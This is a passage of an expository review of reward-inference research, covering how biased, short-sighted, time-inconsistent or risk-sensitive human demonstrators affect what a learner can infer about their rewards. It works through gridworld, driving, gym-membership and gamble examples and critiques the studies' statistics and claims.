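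The Boltzmann setting is more plausible because the demonstrator is close to rational when much is at stake. With β at 10, she picks the better of two actions 73 per cent of the time when their values differ by 0.1, and almost always when they differ by 1.

### The same comparison on a grid

Random MDPs have no spatial layout, so Chan and colleagues repeated the comparison in a 5 × 5 gridworld adapted from Frozen Lake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses ice while avoiding holes. The demonstrator can start on any ice cell. She moves in the direction she chooses with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips to one side. Falling into a hole gives her a reward of −10. Two cells hold rewards, each worth between 0 and 4, which gives 25 possible reward settings. If these are equally likely, the starting log loss is 3.22. Reaching a hole or a reward sends her back to the start.

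The curves closely resembled those from the random MDPs, though Chan and colleagues tried a narrower range of settings here. When they inspected the policies, they found that irrational demonstrators behaved differently under different rewards even when the rational demonstrator's policy stayed the same. Optimists, for example, would sometimes risk falling into a hole to reach the larger reward.

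The grid's design does favour the biased demonstrators. If slips to either side are equally likely, a demonstrator who takes one step alongside a hole has a 10 per cent chance of losing 10, an expected loss of 1. That equals the gap between one reward setting and the next, even before counting the reward she misses by falling in. A rational demonstrator near a hole therefore moves mainly to avoid it. The learner already knows the penalty for falling in, and her moves there depend little on the rewards it is trying to infer. Many real tasks, including driving, share this feature, and Chan and colleagues found a similar benefit from short planning horizons in a simulated motorway merge. With a milder penalty, the rational demonstrator might have revealed more.

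### Best settings and typical ones

The main comparison sets the best of many biased demonstrators against a single rational one. Six of the planners can be made rational by the right setting, so the best setting of each should at worst match the rational planner. Chance also favours the biased demonstrators. If a bias had no effect, and an experimenter measured ten settings and the rational baseline with equal and independent random error, at least one of the ten would still beat the baseline 10 times out of 11. Chance is unlikely to account for the whole result, because the advantage grew with more data and the grid produced similar curves. Still, finding that at least one setting helps supports only a weak claim about any one bias.

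The benefit shrinks away from the best settings, and extreme settings usually hurt. Some of this follows from the formulas. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, so the log loss stays at 4.16 no matter how long the learner observes her. With a discount of 0, or a single step of planning, her choices depend only on immediate rewards, so the learner finds out about the others only if she wanders next to them. A bias often helps in some range between full rationality and these extremes, but the experiment does not show how many people fall within that range. Estimating the benefit of real human biases would require averaging over the biases people have in the tasks they face.

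Comparing the biases at their best settings is right for a different purpose, which is deciding how to train people to demonstrate tasks to a robot. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act irrationally during the demonstration, for instance short-sightedly. A designer who could choose the bias would naturally choose its most informative setting. The simulations cannot show whether people could keep up a prescribed bias accurately enough, and Chan and colleagues say that user studies would be needed.

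Chan and colleagues' significance test adds little because it uses a huge number of simulated runs, and with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Runs in the same MDP also share its transition probabilities, so the relevant sample for a claim about small random MDPs in general is the 20 environments. The error bars on the curves are a better guide because they come from resampling whole environments.

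Neither test covers larger problems. With ten states and 64 candidate rewards, the learner can run every candidate through the planner, and the true reward is certain to be among them. A learner watching a person cook would have no such list, and it would have to approximate both the planning and the inference. Shah and colleagues found that the losses from approximate planning could outweigh the gains from a better account of the demonstrator's bias. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from small worlds and that more realistic replications are needed.

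Hardly anyone expects human demonstrators to be perfectly rational, and the field usually assumes Boltzmann noise. In the random MDPs, the Boltzmann planner was one of the three most informative, so part of the finding is that the field's usual model of people already describes a more informative demonstrator than an optimal one. A harder test is to compare each systematic bias with a Boltzmann demonstrator that has a well-chosen β. Optimism and the flattened probabilities were at least competitive in that comparison, but it is less clear that the other biases are more informative than noise.

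Giles and Chan used a Boltzmann demonstrator as their baseline, and their results were mixed. On a grid very similar to this one, the newcomer lost her advantage at a β of 10, the value at which Boltzmann behaviour was most informative in Chan and colleagues' random MDPs. In the choice between apples and bananas, the experienced demonstrator revealed more if the actions were reliable enough, and otherwise the newcomer did. Giles and Chan also tried random MDPs with three to six states. A single trajectory from a newcomer carried less information than one from the experienced demonstrator, but the newcomer compared better once the learner had combined many trajectories, presumably because someone whose behaviour is changing repeats herself less.

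### From the curves to the abstract

In the abstract of their 2021 paper, Chan and colleagues conclude that "Irrationality fundamentally helps rather than hinder reward inference", if the learner accounts for it correctly. The curves support only a narrower claim, that in two kinds of small environment, seven of the eight biases can make a demonstrator more informative than a perfectly rational one, if the bias has a suitable strength and the learner knows exactly what it is. In the body of the paper, they write more cautiously that irrationalities "sometimes hinder, but sometimes help".

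Every log loss in this comparison comes from a learner that knows the person's bias and uses the correct planner. When Chan and colleagues replaced that planner with a standard Boltzmann one, the harm to inference was far larger than any difference between the biases. The experiment does overturn their initial expectation that a noisy or biased person must be harder to learn from, even for a learner that understands her.

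The study circulated as a preprint and belongs to a short run of related work that includes Shah and colleagues' 2019 paper and Giles and Chan's 2020 NeurIPS workshop paper. In his 2026 post looking back at another of his papers, about people who are still discovering their own preferences, Lawrence Chan writes that AI safety researchers have largely abandoned the formal study of reward learning. He thinks they had good reason, since the formal models were too hard to apply to large AI systems and yielded little theoretical insight. He mentions Joar Skalse, whose identifiability theorems appear in the previous sections, as someone who has continued the work.

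## Short-sightedness and inconsistent discounting

Chan and colleagues tested short planning horizons in a simulated motorway merge, where the learner could no longer calculate every probability exactly. The driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two cars travel at a constant speed of 0.8, but she wants to keep her own speed at 1.2. Her reward penalises the squared difference between her speed and 1.2, and has further terms for collisions and for her distance from the middle of a lane. The learner knows the whole reward except the weight on the speed penalty, which is 0.5, 1, 2 or 4.

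The driver works out the best actions for the next few steps, carries out the first, and then plans again from her new position. Chan and colleagues gave her a planning horizon of 3, 5 or 7 steps and supplied that horizon to the learner. One version of the learner used approximate Bayesian inference over the four reward weights. Another used continuous inverse optimal control, a method by Levine and Koltun that searches for the single set of weights that best explains a trajectory. For the second version, they measured the cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. They also planned a new trajectory with the estimated weights and scored it on a scale where the best trajectory gets 1 and driving straight ahead at constant speed gets 0.

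| Planning horizon | Log loss, Bayesian inference | Cosine similarity, second method | Score of the new trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With four equally likely weights, the log loss starts at ln 4, or 1.386, so the learner gained almost nothing from watching the driver with a horizon of 7. She merged between the two cars whatever the weight was. The drivers with shorter horizons also merged there when the weight was low, but when it was high enough, they went off the road to overtake the front car.

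A likely explanation is that the penalty for slowing down begins at once, while the penalty for swerving builds up as the car gets further from the lane. A driver who settles in behind the front car travels at 0.8, so the squared difference is 0.16, which gives a penalty per step of 0.08 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.64 at a weight of 4. If she plans three or five steps ahead, the larger penalty can outweigh the part of the swerve's penalty that she foresees. If she plans seven steps ahead, the swerve looks worse than slowing down at all four weights.

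The log losses fit this account. If two of the four weights send the driver off the road, the learner always ends up with two equally likely candidates and a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693. If only the largest weight does, the average log loss is three quarters of ln 3, or 0.824. The log losses for horizons of 3 and 5 are almost exactly these values, respectively.

The second method gives weaker support. Chan and colleagues started its search from the true weights to avoid a poor local solution. A search that barely moved would have scored close to 1, so the two high similarities show only that the evidence did not move the estimate far from the true weights. The ranking of the two short horizons also depends on the measure, because the less accurate estimate produced the better driving.

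The Bayesian figures also depend on an invented observation model. The simulated driver never acts at random, so in principle tiny differences in her steering could have revealed the weight even at a horizon of 7. Chan and colleagues used a model in which similar trajectories have similar probabilities, so their log losses measure differences large enough to notice. That is sensible, because a real driver's steering would vary anyway. But the experiment had no real driver, and nobody could tell a learner exactly how many steps ahead a real one was planning. Even the longest horizon was short, because the simulation advanced a tenth of a second at a time. If the planner used the same steps, the most far-sighted driver looked 0.7 seconds ahead.

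In the simpler case of the 5 × 5 grid with holes in the ice, suppose one reward cell is worth 4 and the other is worth either 1 or 0. A rational person takes the detour around a hole towards the cell worth 4 either way. A person who plans only five steps ahead heads for the smaller reward if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth 0. Like the short-sighted person at the fork, she earns less than the rational person, but her path reveals more about the rewards, in this case whether the smaller one is worth 1 or 0.

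### Plans that change with time

A person with a low but constant discount factor is short-sighted but consistent. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value to her by the same fraction, so if she now prefers the later of two future rewards, she will still prefer it when they are closer. A person who always plans five steps ahead can be inconsistent. She ignores a reward six steps away but counts it in full once it is five steps away, so she may abandon a plan without learning anything new.

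Hyperbolic discounting produces the same kind of change more gradually. In its usual form, it gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt). If k is 1 per day, the first day of delay halves a reward's value, but the delay from day 30 to day 31 reduces it by only about 3 per cent. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives an example. A hyperbolic discounter takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because with this k the $110 is worth only $55 to her. She prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, however, because the $110 is worth $3.44 to her and the $100 only $3.23. But when day 30 arrives, she prefers the $100.

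*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) notes that exponential discounting, with its constant γ, is the only kind that never leads to such reversals. For every other kind, "the best policy" is ambiguous, because the person's judgement depends on when she makes it. The paper's example is a gym membership. Buying the membership gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefit one step after that gives 30. The person can also go home, either at the start or after buying, for a reward of 0.

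Suppose k is 1. At the start, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better. What she does depends on how she deals with this conflict:

- A resolute planner sticks to the preferences she had at the start, so she buys the membership and exercises.
- A naïve planner makes the same plan but reconsiders at every step, without foreseeing that she will. She buys the membership and then goes home.
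- A sophisticated planner foresees that she would go home after buying, which would leave her with −1, so she never buys the membership.

The naïve planner's behaviour is itself evidence of inconsistency. An exponential discounter who makes no errors might buy a membership and exercise, or stay away, but she would not buy one and then go home at any value of γ. In this example the naïve planner can also reveal more about her reward than the others. Suppose the learner knows the costs and the discount function, and the benefit of exercise is 20, 30 or 40 with equal probability. Exercising seems worthwhile at the start if the benefit exceeds 27, but after the purchase only if it exceeds 32. A person who doesn't discount at all would exercise for any benefit above 17.

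| Planner | Benefit of 20 | Benefit of 30 | Benefit of 40 | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | exercises | exercises | exercises | 1.10 |
| Resolute | stays away | exercises | exercises | 0.46 |
| Sophisticated | stays away | stays away | exercises | 0.46 |
| Naïve | stays away | buys, then goes home | exercises | 0 |

The resolute and sophisticated planners each change their behavior at a single value of the benefit, and the naïve planner changes hers at both of those values. If she buys the membership but doesn't use it, the learner can infer that the benefit lies between 27 and 32, which it couldn't infer from either decision alone.

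### Temptation as evidence

Evans and colleagues built a learner around this idea. Their demonstrators walk around a small grid of streets to eat at one of two branches of a donut store (D1 and D2), a vegetarian cafe, or a noodle shop. One demonstrator, Alice, takes the shortest route towards the cafe but stops for donuts when she passes D2. Her route makes little sense for a consistent person, who would have either gone to D1 for donuts, since it was closer, or kept walking to the cafe.

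A naïve hyperbolic discounter might well take this route. Suppose that k is 1, a donut is worth 10, and the cafe is worth an unknown amount U. From her starting point, D1 is six steps away and the cafe is nine, so she sets out for the cafe if U/10 is more than 10/7, or U is above 14.3. At the turning for D2, the donuts are one step away and the cafe is three, so she gives in if 10/2 is more than U/4, or U is below 20. A learner that observes her set out for the cafe and then give in can infer that she values the cafe more than the donuts, but less than twice as much, whereas one that observes only where she ate would conclude that she preferred donuts.

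Another demonstrator, Beth, has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route to the cafe to avoid D2. Her detour also narrows the range of preferences that could explain her behavior. If she cared much less about the cafe, she would have gone straight to D1, and if she cared much more, she could have walked past D2 without giving in.

The learner is not told which kind of person it is observing. It starts with a prior over the value of each restaurant, the strength of discounting, the amount of Boltzmann noise and the person's beliefs about which places are open. The prior also covers whether the person discounts at all and, if so, whether she is naïve or sophisticated. The learner then updates all of these together using Bayes' rule. This problem is harder than the one Chan and colleagues studied, where the learner was given the exact bias, so the answers are less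 certain. Alice might be naïve, but she might also be choosing very noisily, not know that D1 is open, or prefer the donuts at D2. Beth might have wanted noodles and found the shop closed.

From several outings by the same person, the learner inferred that she probably preferred the place she had chosen less often. In one example, she ate at the donut store twice and at the cafe once, taking Beth's detour to reach the cafe. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the cafe, and this probability rose when Evans and colleagues made very noisy choices less likely in the prior. A learner that ruled out time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and had to treat her trip to the cafe as noise.

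Evans and colleagues tested whether such inferences were reasonable by asking people to make them too. In the first experiment, 120 participants had already seen evidence that the person liked the cafe, and knew that she had accurate information about the restaurants. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it. In the second, 71 participants wrote their own explanations without this background, and the three kinds of explanation they found most plausible for each route matched the model's. Temptation ranked below false beliefs and ordinary preferences. Evans and colleagues point out that temptation explains the routes only if the values of the restaurants fall within a narrow range, such as 14.3 to 20 for U.

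The third experiment tested the inference from three outings, and its result is weak. Of 50 participants, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the cafe, with a reported 95 per cent margin of 7 points either way, so the range includes an even split. If each participant gave one independent yes-or-no answer, the margin should be about 14 points. The 54 per cent figure is close to a probability of 0.59, but this also means little, because the share of people who choose an answer doesn't measure how confident each person is.

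All three experiments use human judgement as the standard. They show that people explain behaviour by temptation when they have reason to, and that a Bayesian learner can do the same given suitable assumptions. They can't show that people or the learner are correct about what a real person wants, because Alice and Beth are fictional. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority for later work.

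### What a known discount function leaves open

Skalse and Abate ask whether a learner could work out what a person should do if she discounted exponentially. They find that in general it could not, even with unlimited data and knowledge of the exact discount function, the exact level of Boltzmann noise, and whether the person is resolute, naïve or sophisticated.

Their argument begins with an exact description of the ambiguity for naïve and sophisticated planners. A Boltzmann choice depends only on the gaps between the Q-values of the available actions. Two rewards therefore produce identical behaviour exactly when, in every state s, the Q-values under one equal the Q-values under the other minus some number Φ(s), the same for every action. This is potential shaping adapted to the person's own way of discounting. Skalse and Abate prove that for any reward and any choice of Φ, an alternative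 reward of this kind exists. They construct it by working backwards from the end of the task, which is why their theorems cover only tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps. (Hyperbolic weights add up to infinity, so values in an endless task might not be finite.)

The gym shows why this matters. Add 20 to the reward for buying the membership, and subtract 40 from whatever the person does next.

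| Action | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go home at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the membership | −1 | 19 |
| Go home after buying | 0 | −40 |
| Exercise | −16 | −56 |
| Enjoy the benefit | 30 | 30 |

The hyperbolic discounter halves anything one step away, so at the start the later loss of 40 cancels the bonus of 20. Buying and exercising is still worth 19 − 56/2 + 30/3 = 1, and buying and going home is still worth −1. Once she has bought the membership, exercising and going home are each worth 40 less than under the original reward, so the gap between them is unchanged. She therefore behaves identically under the two rewards, whichever of the three planners she uses, and more data would not help tell the rewards apart.

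For someone with a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus and the loss do not cancel. Under the original reward, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, so she should do it. Under the altered reward, it is worth 19 − 50.4 + 24.3 = −7.1, so she should stay at home. The learner cannot determine whether she should buy and exercise or stay at home.

Skalse and Abate prove two general versions. In both, for whatever reward the person has, there is another that would produce the same behaviour from her but a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. The first version covers any two discount functions that differ at some delay short enough to matter in the task, but it guarantees this ambiguity only in at least one environment. The second covers nearly all environments, requiring only that the person's actions can affect her chance of reaching some state before the end, but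 the two discount functions must differ in the weight they give to the next step.

Although the paper is about non-exponential discounting, the second theorem applies equally to two exponential discounters with different factors. If a person is known to discount at 0.7, her choices leave the same kind of doubt about what she should do at 0.9. The ambiguity arises because the discounting behind her choices differs from the discounting a machine will use to plan for her. If the machine used her discount function and planned as she does, the two gym rewards would lead it to the same actions. These theorems also assume that the learner has her discount function right, and assuming the wrong discount factor adds further errors.

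### Short lists and all possible rewards

Chan and colleagues found that a human's short-sightedness can help a learner that knows about it, while Skalse and Abate proved that even when the learner knows how the human discounts, the reward remains too ambiguous for a patient planner. Both results hold because they answer different questions. Chan and colleagues measured how much a learner gains on average when the true reward is on a short list of candidates. Skalse and Abate considered every possible reward and asked whether any besides the true one would also fit the human's behavior.

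The example of the naïve gym member fits both results. When the only candidates were benefits of 20, 30 and 40, her behaviour identified the reward exactly. If the altered reward from the table is added as a fourth candidate, it produces the same behaviour as a benefit of 30, so when she buys the membership and goes home, the learner divides its probability equally between the two. Its average log loss still falls from 1.39 at the start to 0.35. Her behaviour is therefore very informative on average, but if she goes home, it remains unclear whether a patient person in her position should exercise.

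The altered reward is also bizarre, because it favours buying a membership but severely penalises going home afterwards. A learner with ordinary background knowledge would give it a very low prior probability, and the short lists of candidate rewards in the simulations exclude such rewards. In the driving task, for example, the learner already knew the weight on every other feature. The inference depends heavily on this background knowledge, which cannot be tested with behaviour under a known discount function because the excluded rewards fit the data equally well.

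Economists studying repeated choices have reached a similar view. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use a simpler form of inconsistency called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies every future reward by a present-bias factor on top of an ordinary discount factor. Their model of noisy choice gives the same probabilities as the Boltzmann formula. They prove that if both factors are known and one action's utility is fixed at zero in every state, a sophisticated person's choice probabilities uniquely determine all her other utilities.

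This is compatible with Skalse and Abate because it assumes that going home is worth 0 whether or not the person has bought a membership. That assumption rules out the altered gym reward, in which going home after buying has a reward of −40, and every other reward that shifts all of a state's Q-values by the same amount. Abbring and colleagues stress that fixing a utility in this way is a substantive assumption, although it is standard in their field and choice data cannot refute it. It also affects the model's predictions for many changes in the person's circumstances. The assumption is plausible in some tasks, where doing nothing may have the same value in every state, but a person who feels guilty about an unused membership would violate it.

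By the same theorem, if the two discount factors are unknown, every guess about them fits the choices perfectly, with its own set of utilities. More assumptions can sometimes remove this ambiguity. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, proves that choices can determine the present bias, the ordinary discount factor and the utilities together, provided that the person is sophisticated, the problem has a final period, her utilities do not change over time, and some pairs of actions give the same immediate reward. As the final period approaches, she has less future left to consider but the immediate rewards stay the same, so changes in her behaviour reveal how heavily she was weighing the future.

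A model that is identified in theory may still be hard to estimate with a realistic amount of data. In a related model, Abbring and colleagues found that one can estimate the product of the two discount factors precisely, but that present bias is hard to separate from ordinary impatience. They suggest looking directly for preference reversals, or for people who give up future options to bind themselves, as Beth does in a small way by taking her detour.

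### Impatience as error or preference

The theorems about patient planning matter only if a machine should plan more patiently than the person does. Chan and colleagues' definition counts a low discount factor as an error. But a person who consistently discounts at 0.5 never abandons her plans, so her behaviour gives no evidence that she disagrees with herself. If her impatience is a preference, a machine in the same environment could simply copy her. The extra information in her choices is most useful when the machine is meant to correct her.

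Short planning horizons are easier to call errors. The driver who leaves the road to avoid slowing down gives no weight to what happens a few steps later because she hasn't worked it out. One test for this kind of error is whether the person would choose differently if someone showed them the consequences. The driver probably would, but a smoker who already knows the risks may not. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking perfectly and still be wrong about what they value.

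The difficulty with hyperbolic discounters is that their preferences change over time. On the day someone buys a gym membership, she wants to exercise, and the next day she doesn't. Skalse and Abate prove a result that favours her earlier preference. If one policy earns more total undiscounted reward than another, a hyperbolic discounter will prefer it when she considers the two from far enough ahead, because hyperbolic weights become nearly equal at long delays. Exponential discounters with γ close to 1 will prefer it too. Patient planning therefore matches what she would choose for herself far enough in advance, so it isn't only an outsider's standard.

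However, a judgement made in advance is not necessarily better. The person who buys the membership doesn't have to exercise yet and may underestimate how unpleasant it will be. Someone who always sides with the planner would also deny Alice every donut, although she plainly enjoys them. Nor does all delay come from inconsistency. Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, conclude that people who put off work may be making a mistake or timing it sensibly.

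The choice between these views changes the reward that the learner infers. Suppose someone never buys a gym membership, and her costs are 1 and 16 as before. If the learner assumes that she doesn't discount the future, it infers that the benefit is worth less than 17 to her. If it assumes that she is a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter with k equal to 1, the benefit could be worth anything up to 32. Her choices in this one situation fit both assumptions, but a machine that plans patiently would leave her at home under the first and might well send her to the gym under the second.

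Treating a person's impatience as a settled preference also requires it to be reasonably stable. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, measured people's discounting repeatedly and found that it varied systematically within the same individual. If someone discounts steeply one month and mildly the next, a machine that adopts her discount function has to choose which month's to use, and a learner that assumes one fixed function will misinterpret some of her choices.

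Commitment is the best behavioural evidence of whether a person sides with their earlier plan or the later temptation. Beth walks further to avoid the donut store so that her later self can't choose it, which suggests that she regards the temptation as something to overcome. Alice, who set out for the cafe and ended up eating donuts, gives no such sign, so even a machine that knows her discount function exactly still has to decide whether to lead her past the store next time.

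## Risk attitudes and mistaken beliefs about chance

Attitudes to risk and beliefs about chance change how much a person values uncertain rewards, just as impatience lowers the value of delayed ones. All three affect reward inference by moving the point at which the person switches from one option to another.

Suppose a person can choose between a guaranteed payoff of 3 and a gamble that pays 0 or θ with equal probability. If she is risk-neutral, she cares only about the average payoff, so she gambles when θ/2 exceeds 3, or θ > 6. If she values an amount x at √x, she compares √3 with ½√θ and gambles only when θ > 12. She is then risk-averse, because each extra unit adds less value than the one before.

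| Candidate values of θ | Risk-neutral person | Person who values x at √x |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 16 | gambles at both | declines at 8, gambles at 16 |
| 4 and 8 | declines at 4, gambles at 8 | declines at both |

If θ is equally likely to be 8 or 16, a learner that knows the risk-averse person's square-root utility can identify θ from that person's choice, and its log loss falls from 0.69 to zero. The risk-neutral person's choice leaves the loss at 0.69. If the candidates are 4 and 8, only the risk-neutral person's choice identifies θ. A risk-seeking person's choice can also be informative. Someone who values x at x² gambles when θ is above about 4.2, so her choice distinguishes 4 from 5, while the other two people would decline the gamble at both values.

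A mistaken belief can have the same effect as an attitude to risk. Someone who is risk-neutral but thinks she has only one chance in four of winning also gambles only when θ is above 12.

### An optimist beside a hole

In a gridworld example from Chan and colleagues, a false belief about chance makes a demonstrator's actions more informative about the rewards. The demonstrator stands next to a hole, and the two rewards are worth either 4 and 1 or 1 and 4. A rational demonstrator moves away from the hole in both cases. An optimistic one (ω = 3.16) moves towards the larger reward, which is up in the first case and down in the second.

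In a simplified version, the hole is on the demonstrator's left, safe ice is on her right, and the rewards of 4 and 1 are directly above and below her, in either order. As before, she slips to each side with probability 0.1 and loses 10 if she falls in. Reaching the ice on the right is worth 3.5, because she can get to the larger reward from there by a safer route. By the true odds, moving towards the 4 is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.1 × 3.5 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.55, and moving right is worth 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.3. The rational demonstrator therefore moves right whether the 4 is above or below her.

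The optimist thinks she has practically no chance of falling in if she moves towards the 4, and she values that move at 3.99. She values moving right at 3.69, partly because she now expects to slip towards the larger reward more than a third of the time. She heads for the 4, which lowers her reward by 0.75 on average. The learner can infer from this move where the larger reward is, but not how much larger it is, since she would make the same move if the rewards were 4 and 3.

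Pessimism can have the opposite effect. In the choice between the gamble and a sure 3, an optimist with ω at 0.1 gambles when θ is above about 4.9, but a pessimist with ω at −0.1 never gambles. Under Chan and colleagues' formula, a bigger prize seems less likely to her, so she never values the gamble at more than 2.8, however large θ is. An observer therefore can't learn anything about θ from her refusals.

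The illusion of control has no effect on this gamble, because its formula leaves even odds unchanged. If the chance of winning θ were 0.8, a person who judged that chance correctly would gamble when θ was above 3.75. With n at 0.1, she would judge it to be 0.53 and gamble only when θ was above 5.6, so her choice would distinguish a θ of 4 from a θ of 8, which the accurate person's would not. Real overconfidence, with n at 2, would lower the switching point to 3.2, so her choice would distinguish a θ of 3 from a θ of 3.5.

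Chan and colleagues don't explain why underrated control was so informative in their random MDPs. One possible reason is that each action led to one of two states. A person who judges the odds correctly mostly compares the likelier state from each action. If she thinks the odds are nearly even, she gives all the possible next states nearly equal weight, so a change in the reward tied to any of them can change her choice.

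### Why the prospect bias was the exception

Chan and colleagues offer little to explain why the demonstrator with the prospect bias never beat the rational one in the random MDPs. They do note that a planner with this bias is equivalent to a rational planner pursuing transformed rewards, with log(1 + r) replacing a positive reward r.

That equivalence suggests an explanation, although they did not test it. The random MDPs had three unknown rewards, one for leaving each of three states. A prospect demonstrator whose rewards are 1, 3 and 4 behaves exactly like a rational demonstrator whose rewards are 0.69, 1.39 and 1.61. She has no distorted view of chance or time that could make her choices vary in new ways. The logarithm also reduces a ratio of 4 to 1 to one of 2.3 to 1. An optimal policy here depends only on the ratios between rewards, so candidate rewards with similar ratios are more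 likely to share a policy.

The logarithm can also make a demonstrator's behavior more informative about rewards. If nothing else is at stake, rewards of 1 and 2 lead a rational person to the same policy as rewards of 2 and 4. After the logarithm, the two pairs have slightly different ratios, so a prospect demonstrator might treat them differently. The simulation results suggest that this gain in information was smaller than the loss. If none of the random rewards was negative, the loss-aversion parameter c had no effect, so trying more values of it could not have helped.

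The prospect bias can still be informative. In the gamble, a person who values x at log(1 + x) switches when θ is 15, so her choices distinguish a θ of 8 from a θ of 16, as do those of the person who values x at √x.

### Caution as a set of probabilities

A learner watching a real person would have to infer her attitude to risk as well as her reward. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, did this with coherent risk measures, which come from mathematical finance. They work with costs instead of rewards. A risk measure ρ turns an uncertain cost Z into a single number, and it is coherent if it satisfies four conditions:

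- If Z never exceeds Z′, then ρ(Z) does not exceed ρ(Z′).
- Adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to ρ.
- Multiplying every outcome by a positive number multiplies ρ by that number.
- The risk of two costs together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

A theorem by Artzner and others from 1999 shows that every such measure has the form

ρ(Z) = max over q in P of Σ q(i) × Z(i)

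Here P, which Singh and colleagues call the risk envelope, is a set of probability distributions over the outcomes. The person behaves as if the worst distribution in P were the true one. If P contains only the true probabilities, she is risk-neutral. If it contains every possible distribution, she considers only the worst outcome.

A common example is conditional value at risk, the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Someone who judges the even gamble by the worst two-thirds of its outcomes counts all of the losing half and only a third of the winning half, so she acts as if her chance of winning were one in four. She gambles only when θ is above 12.

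Singh and colleagues chose sets of probabilities because utility functions cannot explain some human choices. In the Ellsberg paradox, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People prefer to draw from the first urn when red pays $10, and also when black pays $10. No single belief about the second urn can explain both choices, however much people value the money. A person would make both choices if they judged each bet by its worst case and their set of probabilities, or envelope, put the share of red in the second urn anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The second urn's worst case would then be a 0.4 chance of winning with either colour, compared with 0.5 for the first urn.

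When the learner knows the costs, each observed choice rules out some possible envelopes. In the gamble, if the person refuses at a known θ of 8, her lowest probability of winning is no more than 3/8. If she accepts at 16, it is at least 3/16. Singh and colleagues prove that, for one-step decisions with suitably curved costs, enough choices let the learner predict all the person's other choices exactly. When the costs are also unknown, the data constrain the products of probabilities and cost weights. The learner can sometimes separate the two because the probabilities must add up to 1, and so must the weights. This method worked well on one simulated problem with three unknown weights, but Singh and colleagues have no general guarantee for it.

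### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Singh and colleagues tested the method on ten people in a driving simulator. Each participant followed a car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car changed lanes with probability 0.1, or carried on as before, sped up or slowed down with probability 0.3 each. Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. They practised for about a minute, then drove for a minute to provide training data and another to provide test data. The learner estimated six cost weights and a risk envelope for each driver, and assumed Boltzmann noise in their choices. The comparison model was risk-neutral, used the true probabilities and estimated only the cost weights.

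The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better for all ten drivers. Its errors were 2.6 to 22 per cent smaller, and about 11 per cent smaller on average. It also predicted relative speed along the road better for nine of the ten, by up to 23 per cent. The improvement was largest for cautious drivers. One of them stayed about six car lengths back, and in her estimated envelope the probability of the leader slowing down ranged from 0.5 to 0.85, although the true figure was 0.3. Singh and colleagues attribute some of the model's mistakes about this driver to overfitting, and say that more training data should narrow the range. For a driver who followed at about three car lengths, the two models did equally well.

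These results concern prediction, and nobody knew the drivers' true cost weights, so the experiment cannot show that the risk-sensitive model estimated them more accurately. But the estimates can depend heavily on the assumption about risk. For one driver, the risk-neutral model put a weight of 0.23 on falling too far behind and 0.19 on getting too close, while the risk-sensitive model gave 0.64 and 0.07. A learner using the risk-neutral model would conclude that this driver cared almost as much about keeping clear of the leader as about keeping up, while one using the risk-sensitive model would conclude that keeping up mattered far more.

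The comparison also cannot show that the drivers disliked risk, because the risk-neutral model used the true probabilities, which the participants had to guess. A driver who didn't mind risk but thought the leader braked half the time would also have kept her distance. The risk-sensitive model could represent her with an envelope containing a single, wrong distribution. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the setting mixes risk with uncertainty about the odds. A comparison with a risk-neutral model that used estimated probabilities would have been more informative.

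### Learning the shape of a utility function

Other work represents a person's attitude to risk as a curve that transforms outcomes. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) uses a curve from prospect theory, which treats outcomes above a reference point as gains and outcomes below it as losses. The paper's planner applies the curve to the difference between what a person gets and what she expected. Suppose the curve is a square root on each side. If losses and gains count equally, the even gamble is worth θ/2 to her, and she switches at θ = 6, like a risk-neutral person. If losses count double, the gamble is worth only θ/5, and she switches at θ = 15. A learner that knew about the square root but not the reference point would wrongly predict a switch at θ = 12 in both cases.

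Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, apply the curve to the total reward instead. Their demonstrator follows the policy π that maximises

E[ U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H) ]

where H is the number of steps and U is an increasing utility function. If U is a straight line, she is risk-neutral. If it flattens out as the total grows, she is risk-averse, and if it steepens, she seeks risk.

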